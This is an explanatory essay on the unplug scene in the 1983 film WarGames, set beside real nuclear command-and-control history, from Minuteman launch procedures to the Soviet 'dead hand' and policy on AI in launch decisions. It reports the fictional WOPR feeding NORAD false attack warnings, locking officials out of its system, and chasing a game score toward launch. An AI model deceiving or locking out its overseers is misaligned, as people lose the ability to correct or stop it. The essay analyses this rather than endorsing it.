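# WarGames and why NORAD could not simply unplug the WOPR computer

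## What the film says about unplugging the WOPR

In the 1983 thriller *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the WOPR, a military computer, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Late in the film, a general tells his staff to unplug the computer, and an engineer answers that this would make the missiles launch. People have since cited this brief exchange in arguments about whether humans could switch off a dangerous artificial intelligence, though retellings often change what the engineer says.

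The military half of the story takes place at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, a real US-Canadian organisation that warns of air and missile attack. In the film, as in reality, its base is inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The film also makes NORAD responsible for firing back, but TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, points out that in 1983 this was the job of a separate body, Strategic Air Command.

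### How the computer gets the missiles

The film opens with two officers in a missile launch bunker receiving an order to launch, unaware that it is a drill. Both men have to turn a key at the same moment, but the senior officer cannot do it. He takes his hand away and whispers an apology while his junior points a gun at him. In *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film's treatment of screens, Naomi Mandel discusses this scene alongside the next, in which NORAD officials learn how widespread such refusals were. According to TV Tropes, 22 percent of the crews failed to launch.

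John McKittrick, NORAD's chief computer specialist, says the missile crews held back because "they knew what it meant to turn the key". He proposes taking people "out of the loop" and connecting the silos to a computer, the War Operation Plan Response, or WOPR (pronounced "whopper"). The WOPR runs simulated nuclear wars day and night and, a colleague of McKittrick's explains, "looks for ways to improve the score". Its creator, Stephen Falken, named the program Joshua after his dead son. General Jack Beringer, NORAD's commander, dislikes the plan from the start, but it goes ahead.

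Summaries disagree about how much control this plan gives the WOPR. Computational Complexity's *War Games* (2023), a computer science blog post, describes NORAD building an AI to replace the humans it cannot trust to launch. A reader objects in the comments that the system was meant to launch "on human authority", and the film's dialogue supports the reader. McKittrick has removed the crews who turned the keys, but the people above them still decide whether to launch. When a huge Soviet attack appears on the screens and the WOPR recommends full retaliation, Beringer snaps, "I need a machine to tell me that?" During an earlier false alarm, he tells his staff to ready the missiles and get the President on the phone.

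The WOPR therefore cannot launch missiles on its own unless it receives the launch code and the US is at DEFCON 1. DEFCON is the US scale of military readiness, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent or under way. *Wargames (1983)*, the University of Padua's collection of the film's dialogue annotated for Italian students, includes a scene in which an aide reports that someone has got into the file holding the launch codes. McKittrick tells the room not to worry: "The system won't accept the launch code unless we're at DEFCON 1." He adds that he can change the codes in under an hour.

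David Lightman, a Seattle high school student looking for unreleased computer games, dials into the WOPR by accident and guesses the password, "Joshua". He picks Global Thermonuclear War from a list of games, takes the Soviet side and targets Las Vegas and Seattle. NORAD's screens show the simulated strike as a real one until McKittrick's staff work out what has happened. David hangs up, but the WOPR keeps playing the American side and trying to win. It feeds NORAD false sightings of Soviet bombers and submarines, and Beringer raises the alert level in response. The FBI arrests David and brings him to Cheyenne Mountain. He escapes, finds Falken living under another name in Oregon and persuades him to come back.

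When David, Jennifer and Falken reach NORAD, the screens show three hundred Soviet missiles on their way. McKittrick has told General Beringer that this is not another simulation, and Beringer has gone to DEFCON 1. Falken urges him not to fire. He tells Beringer that he is listening to a machine and adds, "do the world a favor and don't act like one", a line that IT Brew singles out in its discussion of the film. Beringer waits for the first impacts. Three of the bases that should have been destroyed, in Alaska, North Dakota and Maine, answer their phones, and the room cheers.

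### The demand and the reply

The cheering stops when the staff find that they cannot stand the missiles down. The WOPR is still playing, and since no human is going to order its counterattack, it has started searching for the launch code itself. The code's ten characters lock into place on the big screen one after another. Scifi-Movies' *wargames 1983* puts the time left at about six minutes.

General Beringer says what most of the audience must be thinking: "Just unplug the goddamn thing!" Computational Complexity quotes the full reply. Another character tells him that this won't work because the WOPR "would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD ..."

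The blog does not name the speaker. *WarGames (1983)* (Zwn Annwn, 2008), an entry on a website where viewers collect errors in films, identifies him as McKittrick and gives the same warning in nearly the same words. His identity matters a little because he argued for this system and ought to know how it behaves. But he has just told Beringer that a simulated attack was real, and before that he told everyone there was no cause for alarm about the codes. Nobody in the film tests his warning by pulling the plug, and the plot goes on as though he is right.

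After quoting the reply, the Computational Complexity post makes the obvious suggestion of unplugging the computers in the silos instead. The commenter points out that the film addresses a similar idea. When someone asks, "Can't we disarm the missiles?", the answer is, "Over a thousand of them? There's no time." That answer is convincing, since only six minutes are left and the silos are spread over several states.

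Logging in and ordering the WOPR to stop fails as well. Falken tries his old password and finds it gone. The staff's own attempts also fail, and one of them complains about hitting a firewall. Several viewers suggest lowering the alert level so that the system would refuse the code, but apparently nobody at NORAD thinks of this. Movie Mistakes lists it as a plot hole.

### What McKittrick is claiming

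McKittrick warns that the missile silos have their own computers, which would keep running if the WOPR were shut down. Those computers would treat the loss of the WOPR as evidence that an enemy had destroyed NORAD. They would then carry out their last stored instructions, which he says are to launch. TV Tropes calls this arrangement "fail-deadly", the usual term for a system designed so that a failure or loss of contact leads to an attack. Such a design is meant to deter an enemy from striking the controller first.

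The general could have the WOPR unplugged in a minute, and nobody in the scene suggests that this would be difficult. He is stopped by how other machines, hundreds of miles away, are expected to behave once it is off. McKittrick's argument does not depend on any resistance from the WOPR, which does not guard its power supply, threaten anyone or ask to stay on.

The failed log-ins are a separate obstacle from the one that rules out unplugging. Scifi-Movies describes the WOPR as locking all access to its own system while it searches for the code, and IT Brew writes of a "lockout of military officials". If that account is right, the machine is keeping people from giving it orders, which a viewer could cite as evidence of a computer resisting its operators. But McKittrick's objection to pulling the plug would have been the same if the log-ins had worked.

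The word "it" in McKittrick's reply is ambiguous. He says that "it" would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD, and the general has just been talking about the WOPR. But if "it" means the WOPR, the computer would have to interpret its own loss of power, which is only possible with a reserve supply that nobody mentions. McKittrick's next sentence is about the computers in the silos, so "it" most naturally means the launch system as a whole, or the part of it that would still be working.

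### Retellings that change the claim

Many people have heard McKittrick's reply as saying that the WOPR itself would misread the loss of power. Tropedia, another wiki of storytelling devices, has an entry on the scene that matches the one on TV Tropes almost word for word, except that the loss is "interpreted by JOSHUA", which then launches everything, rather than misread by the launch sites. A second entry on the same TV Tropes page says only that "the system" would misread it. The main TV Tropes entry also says that the WOPR sends regular "keep-alive" signals to the silos, which is a reasonable guess at the mechanism but does not appear in McKittrick's reply.

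The mistake can create puzzles that the film does not contain. *WarGames (1983)* (JW Pepper, 2016), another viewer's entry, has McKittrick saying that the WOPR itself would launch if unplugged. That leaves unexplained why it did not launch when David shut down the game from his bedroom. The puzzle mostly disappears once the silos are included. David broke a telephone connection between his house and the WOPR, but the WOPR stayed on and linked to the silos, so nothing happened that could have registered at the silos as the loss of NORAD. A reply on the same page suggests instead that McKittrick is wrong because he still thinks the attack is real. But the bases have reported in by the time Beringer makes his demand, and everyone in the room knows that there was no attack.

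Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings* (2024), an article from a university cybersecurity programme, departs further from the script by saying that the computer "starts carrying out the war plan assuming NORAD was destroyed". This treats McKittrick's warning about what would happen after a shutdown as the reason for the attack. In the film, NORAD remains intact and connected to the WOPR throughout, and the machine searches for the launch code because it is trying to win a game that David started.

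Shorter summaries tend to omit the silos. An IMDb synopsis says that "all weapons will launch if the computer is disabled", which is accurate but doesn't explain why. The promotional blurbs are worse. Apple TV advertises a supercomputer that the Pentagon's best minds "cannot shut down or reprogram", and Microsoft's *Wargames* listing says that nobody can. The failed log-ins support the claim about reprogramming, but NORAD can shut the computer down and decides against it because it expects the missiles to launch. ReelViews' *WarGames (United States, 1983)* says that the computer "takes over the silos" to prepare a pre-emptive strike, but NORAD connected the silos to it on purpose, and the strike it is preparing is a retaliation within the game.

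These errors in plot summaries are small and mostly harmless, but they all place the danger in the WOPR rather than in the launch system that people built around it. Together, they turn the story into one about a computer that prevents people from turning it off.

### How the crisis ends

After unplugging the computer, disarming the missiles and logging in have all been ruled out, David turns to games. Falken had told him in Oregon that futility was the one lesson he could never teach Joshua, "that there's a time when you should just give up". His example was tic-tac-toe, which people stop playing once they notice it always ends in a tie. He complained that the people in the war room still believed someone could win a nuclear war.

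David gets the WOPR to play tic-tac-toe, then sets the number of human players to zero so that it plays against itself. Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames* traces that trick to the hackers whom Lasker and Parkes consulted. The WOPR plays faster and faster, every game is a draw, and circuits blow. Zwn Annwn asks why the silos did not launch at that point, if a shutdown was supposed to set them off. According to the correction printed beneath the entry, the WOPR speaks again a moment later, so it had never gone down.

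Meanwhile, the WOPR has found the launch code. It first runs through all its war plans, as it did with tic-tac-toe, from a US first strike and a Soviet first strike to oddities such as "Gabon Surprise". The screens fill with explosions, and every war ends without a winner. Shmoop's *WarGames Quotes* records what the machine then says in its synthesised voice: "A strange game. The only winning move is not to play." The WOPR offers Falken a game of chess and gives up control of the missiles. Beringer orders a return to DEFCON 5 with the WOPR still plugged in.

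## How the silos' launch rule would work, and whether the plot is consistent

McKittrick explains the launch system in a few short sentences, and nobody at NORAD asks him how it works. Viewers have argued about it ever since, and most of their complaints about the plot depend on details they had to fill in themselves.

### From a silent line to a launch

A computer in a North Dakota silo can only detect whether messages from NORAD are still arriving. For a shutdown to affect it, the WOPR would have to send a signal at short, regular intervals, the "keep-alive" that TV Tropes supposes. Each signal would restart a timer in the silo. If the timer ran out before the next signal came, the silo's computer would treat NORAD as destroyed and carry out an order already in its memory, which according to McKittrick is an order to launch. Both the signal and the timer are guesswork, because the film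 establishes only that a shutdown would lead to a launch.

The rule is weak because it treats silence from NORAD as a sign that NORAD has been destroyed. A Soviet warhead could silence NORAD, but so could a broken cable, a failed power supply or a general who had the computer unplugged. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one in a thousand chance of an attack that silences NORAD and a one in a hundred chance of a fault that does the same. Faults would then cause about ten of every eleven silences, and the silos would launch whatever the cause.

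Someone might still want such a system because command posts are very good targets. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that either superpower could disable the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its nuclear arsenal, and thought that 1 percent was probably enough. Such an attack would destroy the organisation that directs the victim's weapons but leave many of the weapons intact. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command and communication sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected with the weapons themselves.

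If missiles can launch only on an order, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing the people who give the orders, without destroying most of the missiles. The silos' rule removes that incentive, because destroying NORAD would trigger the retaliation.

But the rule can only deter an enemy who knows about it. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once held Beringer's job, attaches this condition to his own plan for delayed retaliation in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. In *WarGames* nobody mentions telling the Soviets. Beringer himself learns of the rule from McKittrick with a few minutes left, which suggests that it hadn't been publicized.

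### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a failure or loss of contact leaves it in a harmless state. The usual example is the train driver's dead man's switch. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Locomotive struck by runaway train from quarry* (2009), a British accident bulletin, describes a pedal that the driver must keep pressing while the locomotive moves. If the pressure stops, the brakes come on. The film's silos also rely on a steady signal, but they are fail-deadly because losing it launches the missiles.

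The pedal did not prevent the accident in the bulletin. A pin 5 millimetres thick broke inside the main brake handle, and the driver applied another brake that acted only on the locomotive. Pressure in that brake disabled the pedal. When the crew abandoned the train, nothing stopped it, and the 1,700-tonne train ran into an engine further down the line. Fail-safe devices can fail too, but that leaves people roughly where they would have been without the device, whereas a fail-deadly device that goes off by mistake causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

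Political scientists use these terms a little differently. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) calls forces "fail deadly" if their crews could still use their weapons after losing their leaders, though the crews might choose not to. The film's silos are fail-deadly in a stronger sense, because McKittrick has removed the people who could make that choice. Narang also writes of forces that "fail impotent", which is how a fail-safe arsenal might look to a government under attack.

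### Three rules for a lost signal

When the signal stops, a missile force can hold fire, pass control to other people, or launch. The rule its designers choose has to work for both a real attack and a fault, because the two may look identical from inside a silo.

| Rule when the signal stops | An attack has destroyed NORAD | A fault has silenced NORAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No retaliation from the silos, so the enemy gains by striking NORAD first | No harm done, and engineers repair the fault |
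| Pass control to other people | Retaliation, if those people survive and choose it | Those people can check before acting, but may get it wrong |
| Launch | Retaliation from every silo still working | An accidental nuclear war |

Winnefeld sorts a president's choices in much the same way, by whether the attack is real and whether the president launches. Two of the four outcomes are disasters: failing to answer a real attack, and launching in response to an attack that never happened. If NORAD goes silent, holding fire risks the first and launching risks the second.

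Passing control to other people is an attempt to avoid both. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, compare several ways of doing this. A president can authorise certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Presidential powers can also pass down the legal line of succession, or military command can pass to the defence secretary and then to the most senior officers. Feaver and Geers prefer advance authorisation, partly because the president can take control back once communications return. The danger is that a commander who has everything needed to give a valid order can also make an invalid order look valid.

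Still, people, unlike a timer, can make phone calls. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recounts how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979. NORAD was reporting a large Soviet attack. A second call confirmed the report, and he learned from a third that it was a false alarm. Davis blames a software glitch that apparently nobody could reproduce. The 1979 error was a false warning rather than a false silence, but the silos' rule does not allow for a correcting call in either case.

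The risk of a false silence also builds up over the years. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of one is 1% a year and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one in forty years is then 1 - 0.99^40, or about 33%, and under the silos' rule one is enough to trigger a launch. To keep the forty-year risk below 1%, engineers would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 1 in 4,000.

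The size of the film's missile force makes that harder. If each of a thousand silos has its own line and timer, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch at each silo adds up to about 1% for the whole force. Engineers could add spare lines, or require other evidence of an attack, as the designers of the Soviet "dead hand" did. They could also set longer timers, though that would give an enemy longer to destroy the silos. But contact with real missiles has failed, as it did in Wyoming in 2010.

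### Why the WOPR needs a code

If losing contact with the WOPR is enough to launch the missiles, it seems odd that the computer spends the climax searching for a launch code. A viewer on Movie Mistakes concluded in 2011 that Beringer was right to want it unplugged, because the silos would do nothing until they received an order with the correct code, and an unplugged computer could not send one. Someone replied that disconnecting the computer would launch the missiles without any code, and called this "a stupid failsafe" but not a plot hole.

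The reply is right. A designer could want both rules, because a code stops the wrong person from giving an order while NORAD is working, and the silence rule covers the case where nobody is left to send a code. But together they protect the missiles poorly, because anyone who can cut the line can fire them without knowing the code.

This suggests a better objection, which is that the WOPR is trying to launch the missiles and could do so at once by stopping the signal. Nobody in the film asks why it doesn't. Perhaps the signal runs on separate equipment, or stopping it is not one of the moves the WOPR can make in its game.

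The WOPR's search for the launch code is harder to defend. Movie Mistakes has complaints that nobody can guess a code one character at a time, since a proper lock accepts or rejects the whole code. A code of ten letters and digits has 36^10 possibilities, or about 3,700 trillion. According to TV Tropes, McKittrick's assistant expects the search to take 5.3 minutes, and trying every code in that time would mean about 11.5 trillion guesses a second. If the system did confirm each character separately, the WOPR would need at most 360 guesses and should finish almost immediately, so the slow countdown doesn't fit that kind of lock either.

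### The alert level and the last instructions

McKittrick says that the silos would carry out their "last instructions", which could mean either a permanent order to launch whenever contact fails or whatever NORAD most recently told them. In the dialogue from the University of Padua's collection, Beringer wants the missiles "warmed up and ready to fly" during the first false alarm. During the second, he sends up the bombers, puts the submarines in launch mode and declares DEFCON 1. None of these is an order to launch, but going to DEFCON 1 might give the silos a conditional order to launch if they lose contact with NORAD.

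This would make the system much less reckless. A broken cable in peacetime would do nothing, and the 1% yearly risk in the example would matter only during an alert. Spread evenly over the year, that risk is about 1 in 36,500 for a single day at DEFCON 1, although faults may well be more likely in a crisis. The film would also be closer to Winnefeld's plan, in which a president orders a response that waits a few hours and goes ahead if the president does not survive to cancel it. That plan could start a war by accident only if a false warning and a presidential order coincided with the loss of either the command system or the president, with no successor available. With a permanent order in the silos, losing the signal would be enough. However, the conditional order is a guess that nothing on screen confirms.

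The alert level is the plot's biggest problem. Since the launch code works only at DEFCON 1, Beringer could apparently have made it useless by declaring DEFCON 2. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post calls this "the true solution". If the silos' order to launch if NORAD went silent also depended on DEFCON 1, lowering the alert would also have made it safe to unplug the WOPR.

One possible defence is that Beringer lacked the authority to change the alert level. Albert (2014), answering a question on Movie Mistakes, thinks it unlikely that a real general could change it alone, since the decision belongs to the defence secretary in consultation with the military chiefs. Albert supposes that Beringer had permission in advance. On screen, though, Beringer raises the level with one sentence and lowers it with another at the end.

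A better defence is that the lockout had already made an order to lower the alert level useless. The staff cannot get into the WOPR, and if it keeps the official record of the alert level, announcing a new one in the war room would change only the sign on the wall. TV Tropes points out that the WOPR uses false sightings to trick the humans into raising the alert, which removes the locks on the missiles. That suggests the WOPR could not raise the level itself, but not that people could still lower it after the lockout. The film could have closed the hole by showing someone try to lower the level.

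McKittrick's promise to change the codes in under an hour is no help with little more than five minutes left, but it may explain why the WOPR has to search for them. An intruder has already got into the file that holds the codes, so the WOPR might have been expected to have them. If McKittrick kept his promise, the WOPR would need to find the new ones.

### Unplugging the silos, or faking the signal

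In the Computational Complexity post, Lance Fortnow suggests unplugging the silos' computers instead of WOPR. This would work in principle, because a silo computer without power could not carry out any instructions, unless cutting its power also triggered a launch. But there are over a thousand missiles, so reaching nine in ten of them would still leave more than a hundred. There is also unlikely to be anyone at the silos to unplug the computers, since IMDb's summary says McKittrick's plan has the silos run "without human intervention".

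NORAD might instead have connected another transmitter to imitate the WOPR's signal and then disconnected the WOPR, though nobody in the film suggests this. It would work if the signal were simple, but then the Soviets could destroy NORAD and send a copy of the signal to stop the silos from launching, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. A competent designer would therefore make the signal depend on a secret, and the obvious place to keep the secret is inside the WOPR, where the staff can no longer log in. A standby computer holding the same secret would have solved the problem, and NORAD should have had one, if only so that the staff could switch the WOPR off for repairs.

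It is easier to explain why the overload during the tic-tac-toe game did not set off the launch. As the correction signed by Zwn Annwn points out, the WOPR is soon talking again, so it had not lost all its power. If each silo had a timer, an interruption would be harmless as long as the signal came back before time ran out.

### If McKittrick is wrong

Most of these puzzles disappear if McKittrick is mistaken and unplugging the WOPR would not launch anything, as one viewer on Movie Mistakes believes. Nobody in the film says so, and Beringer has no safe way to find out. Another commenter on Fortnow's post writes that "unplugging won't make it worst lol", and has a point, because the WOPR will launch anyway once it has the tenth character. If everything else has failed when it finds the ninth, pulling the plug seems worth trying, since it would prevent the launch if McKittrick is wrong and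 only bring it forward by a few seconds if he is right.

Unplugging the WOPR adds no risk only if the WOPR is certain to launch anyway. In the film it finds the code, plays out its wars and gives up. If McKittrick was right about the silos, a general who pulled the plug at the ninth character of the code would have started the war that David was about to prevent.

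## What real nuclear missiles do when they lose contact with command

The real NORAD could not have been in Beringer's position, because it does not control the missile silos. According to the Government of Canada's *North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD)*, its three missions are warning of attack from air or space, controlling North American airspace and, since 2006, maritime warning. If the Soviet Union had attacked in 1983, NORAD would have detected the missiles and told the president, who would have decided how to respond.

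NORAD can still do harm by giving a false warning, and the one that woke Brzezinski in 1979 was oddly similar to the film. Davis blames a software glitch, but Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, traces the alarm to a tape simulating a full-scale Soviet attack that had been left in a backup computer. When the backup took over from the main computers, NORAD sent the simulated attack to the other nuclear command centers as though it were real. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later became a persistent critic of how the US controls its nuclear weapons.

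### How a launch order reaches the silos

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at a Minuteman launch control center that is now a museum. Only the president could authorise a launch. The order came over a loudspeaker as a coded message. The two officers on duty checked that it was genuine, unlocked a small red safe and each took out a key. They had to turn the keys at the same time, and the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. No missile could launch until a second "vote" arrived from another launch control center or from an aircraft.

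The second vote weakens McKittrick's case for removing the crews. A Minuteman squadron has fifty missiles and five launch control centers, and votes from any two centers are normally enough to launch. If 22 percent of crews refused, as in the film, and each crew decided independently, the chance that at least two of the five would turn their keys would still be about 99 percent.

The drawn gun in the opening scene has some basis in fact. In a letter in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), Blair confirms that launch officers wore guns when *WarGames* came out. The practice ended a few years later, after an officer accidentally fired his gun on duty.

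The launch code also has a real counterpart. The Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* reported in 1988 that crews had to dial a 16-digit code to enable their missiles, and that only the president or a successor had the numbers. Blair writes in his letter that military commands instead hold all the codes needed for a launch, spread widely so that an attack on the top of the system cannot prevent retaliation. He says the president's own codes cannot unlock a missile. Blair is probably the better guide here, because he is a former launch officer and his version makes more sense if the aim is to survive the loss of Washington. If he is right, the president's control depends partly on officers obeying the rules. U.S. Air Force safety regulations, for example, forbid a commander to use a nuclear weapon before receiving and authenticating a launch order, even in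 an emergency.

### When a crew stops answering

The Minuteman system has a timer similar to the one the film's silos would need. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* discusses an Air Force Magazine article that caused a stir by describing it. Every six hours, the crew must answer a prompt by sending what amounts to a stand-down order. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the system switches to listening for a launch command from an aircraft.

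The missiles stay in their silos unless a valid launch code arrives from outside, so the system is not the American doomsday machine some readers took it for. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian quoted by The War Zone, points out that any other launch control center can respond in place of one that has gone silent. The US rule when contact is lost is therefore to pass control to other people.

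The Airborne Launch Control System, which became operational on 31 May 1967, lets an aircraft crew launch missiles by radioing commands to a receiver at each silo. Earlier airborne command posts could only relay orders to the crews underground, which was no use if those crews were dead or the cables to the silos were cut. The Air Force flew the system on EC-135s when *WarGames* came out, and the Navy's E-6B Mercury carries it today. The system made a Soviet attack on the command system much harder. Each launch control center normally controls ten missiles, and since destroying the center would no longer disable them, an enemy had to aim at roughly ten times as many targets.

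The American backup might not have worked well in a war. Strategic Air Command kept a command plane called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, but Blair, who served in its unit in the early 1970s, recalls that nobody had much confidence in it. A nuclear explosion high above the United States might have wrecked the plane's electronics and brought it down. If the plane had failed, the missiles would have stayed in the ground. That could have left a real attack unanswered, which is a serious weakness in a deterrent, but it would not have started a war.

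The Minuteman system does treat silence from other crews as permission to launch. Blair explains that a single crew's vote can launch all fifty missiles in its squadron after a delay of at least thirty minutes if the other four crews are dead or none of them vetoes it. This allows the last surviving crew to retaliate, but Blair worries that the others might fail to veto a mistaken or unlawful launch because they were confused, negligent or asleep. Still, cutting a cable would not start the timer, because two officers have to turn their keys first.

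### If nobody can reach the president

An aircraft crew also needs an order, and the president may be dead. Feaver and Geers favour authorising commanders in advance, which the United States did for decades. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the instructions that grew out of an authorisation President Eisenhower approved in May 1957. Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself because he feared that a commander might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and their authority was to last only until they could reach the president or a successor.

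Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtained many of the documents. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States, a senior commander had to make every effort to consult the president that was compatible with saving his own command. If the head of Strategic Air Command could not reach the president, he had instructions to order an attack on the Soviet Union. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed.

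Loss of contact was only one of three conditions in the instruction to Strategic Air Command, which survives with many deletions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The instruction applies when a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred, approved procedures have authenticated it, and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff is impossible. If a general lost his line to Washington because someone had unplugged a computer, only the third condition would be met. What the commander may do when all three are met is still classified.

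That safeguard depends on the general remembering all the conditions. Blair writes that Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could send the launch order if the lines to Kennedy went down. Communications problems plagued his forces throughout the crisis. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair's 1993 New York Times article, dates such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, so they were probably in force when the film came out. Blair presumed that they were still in force in 1993.

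The United States could also launch its missiles before an attack destroyed the command system. The National Security Archive (2019) describes how "launch on warning" entered US war plans in the late 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House security staff, argued against it because he did not think the warning systems could reliably show that an attack was under way. President Reagan's policy was to keep the Soviets guessing without relying irrevocably on launch on warning. Beringer faces the same choice when the screens show three hundred incoming missiles, and his decision to wait for the first impacts is consistent with Odom's position.

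### Fifty missiles out of contact in Wyoming

The closest real test came at F.E. Warren Air Force Base on 23 October 2010. Shortly before two in the morning, five launch control centers lost normal communication with all fifty Minuteman III missiles in their squadron, a ninth of the US total. The break lasted about 45 minutes, and none of the missiles launched.

Air Force spokesman John Thomas said in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) that one launch control center had been transmitting in the wrong time slot. The centers regularly query the missiles electronically to check their condition, and these queries had got out of step. Thomas compared the result to fifty people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie channel, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force said there had been no power failure, contrary to early press reports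 repeated in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010).

Investigators later found that a replacement circuit card was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot. Burns (2013) reported in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* that the same thing had happened in 1998, and that the Air Force had never carried out some of the resulting recommendations. The investigators thought that laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing one might have prevented the episode.

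Frank Klotz, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear weapons, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that normal communications returned once the crews could isolate the faulty launch control center and shut it down. In the film, Beringer wants to do the same with the WOPR. If these silos had followed the film's rule, with a timer shorter than 45 minutes, a badly fitted circuit card would have launched fifty nuclear missiles before the crews could restore communications.

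Smaller breaks are common. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the same base, said in a panel discussion at the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, that he lost communication with an individual missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 24-hour shifts, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If he could see all fifty missiles in his squadron, each missile would lose contact about once every 4,300 days, and a force of a thousand would have one loss every four or five days. If he was counting only the ten missiles his own center controlled, a force of that size would have about one a day. This is one man's recollection, and some of the breaks may have lasted only seconds, but it suggests that no designer could responsibly let a silo launch its missile because its line had gone dead.

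People disagreed about how dangerous the Wyoming fault was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* dismissed the alarm, arguing that the missiles could not "have launched themselves" and that aircraft could have launched them if necessary. But Blair wrote in a New York Times article, reprinted as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), that the crews could not have told whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles. VICE's *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong* adds that the crews could not have stopped an attempt either, and suggests that an intruder might have spliced into the underground cables or exploited the radio receivers at the silos.

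Thomas insisted that there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch. He may well have been right about that night, since investigators found a loose card and no intruder. Blair argued that the crews did not know this at the time. Crews normally help protect the missiles by vetoing someone else's launch vote, which they cannot do if the veto doesn't reach the silo. An intruder would still have needed a working route to the missiles and valid codes, so losing contact removed one of several safeguards. Security forces took several hours to check all fifty sites.

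### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", was closer to the film's silos. It could send launch orders to the country's missiles after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Blair described it in 1993 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated important details.

On his account, the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military, first had to switch the system on in a crisis by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocked the missiles. Equipment at the station then monitored for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it put together a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. Those rockets broadcast the order during a flight of about thirty minutes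 over the missile fields. The missiles below launched without any action by their own crews.

On 13 November 1984, the year after *WarGames* was released, the Soviets tested a command rocket that could relay launch orders to missiles. It flew from the Kapustin Yar test site and sent an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched itself towards a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights and took them for a routine test.

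Unplugging a computer in Moscow would not have set this system off. In peacetime it was not switched on, and even in a crisis it required nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact with command. In the film, losing contact is enough to make the silos launch, though perhaps only at DEFCON 1.

Accounts differ about whether anyone could have stopped Perimeter once those conditions were met. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a 2009 book about the system, describes three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would have had to decide whether to launch the command rockets. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, likewise says the system transfers launch authority to whoever is in the bunker. Both versions involve people, but they disagree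 about whether those people could choose not to launch. The War Zone leans towards Hoffman's version and calls the system semi-automatic. That seems the safer description, though an officer who has felt the ground shake and lost contact with Moscow may not feel he has much choice.

Blair noted that the Soviet conditions were close to those in the American instructions, which were nuclear explosions on home soil and no contact with the leadership. The Americans gave generals the authority to launch in that situation. Soviet leaders disliked giving subordinates that kind of authority, Blair wrote later, and built machinery instead. McKittrick also prefers machinery to people, but he fears that crews will not launch when ordered, whereas the Soviet leaders did not want officers who could launch without orders.

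The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which is puzzling if they meant it to deter an attack. Two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told Wired that it was partly meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said a leader who believed that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. If so, Perimeter may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely, even though it added a new way for a war to start by accident.

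### AI and the decision to launch

Current US policy is that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise that principle. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The act's provision is a statement of policy rather than a detailed prohibition, and the Biden-Xi affirmation is an understanding between two leaders, one of whom has since left office. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) discusses what human control should require in practice.

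Some strategists have argued for more automation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two retired military officers, called for an American dead hand, and other experts quickly objected. The War Zone found no evidence that the US had such a system or was planning one. The idea has some logic, because an enemy may doubt that a president would retaliate, and automated retaliation would not depend on the president's resolve. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

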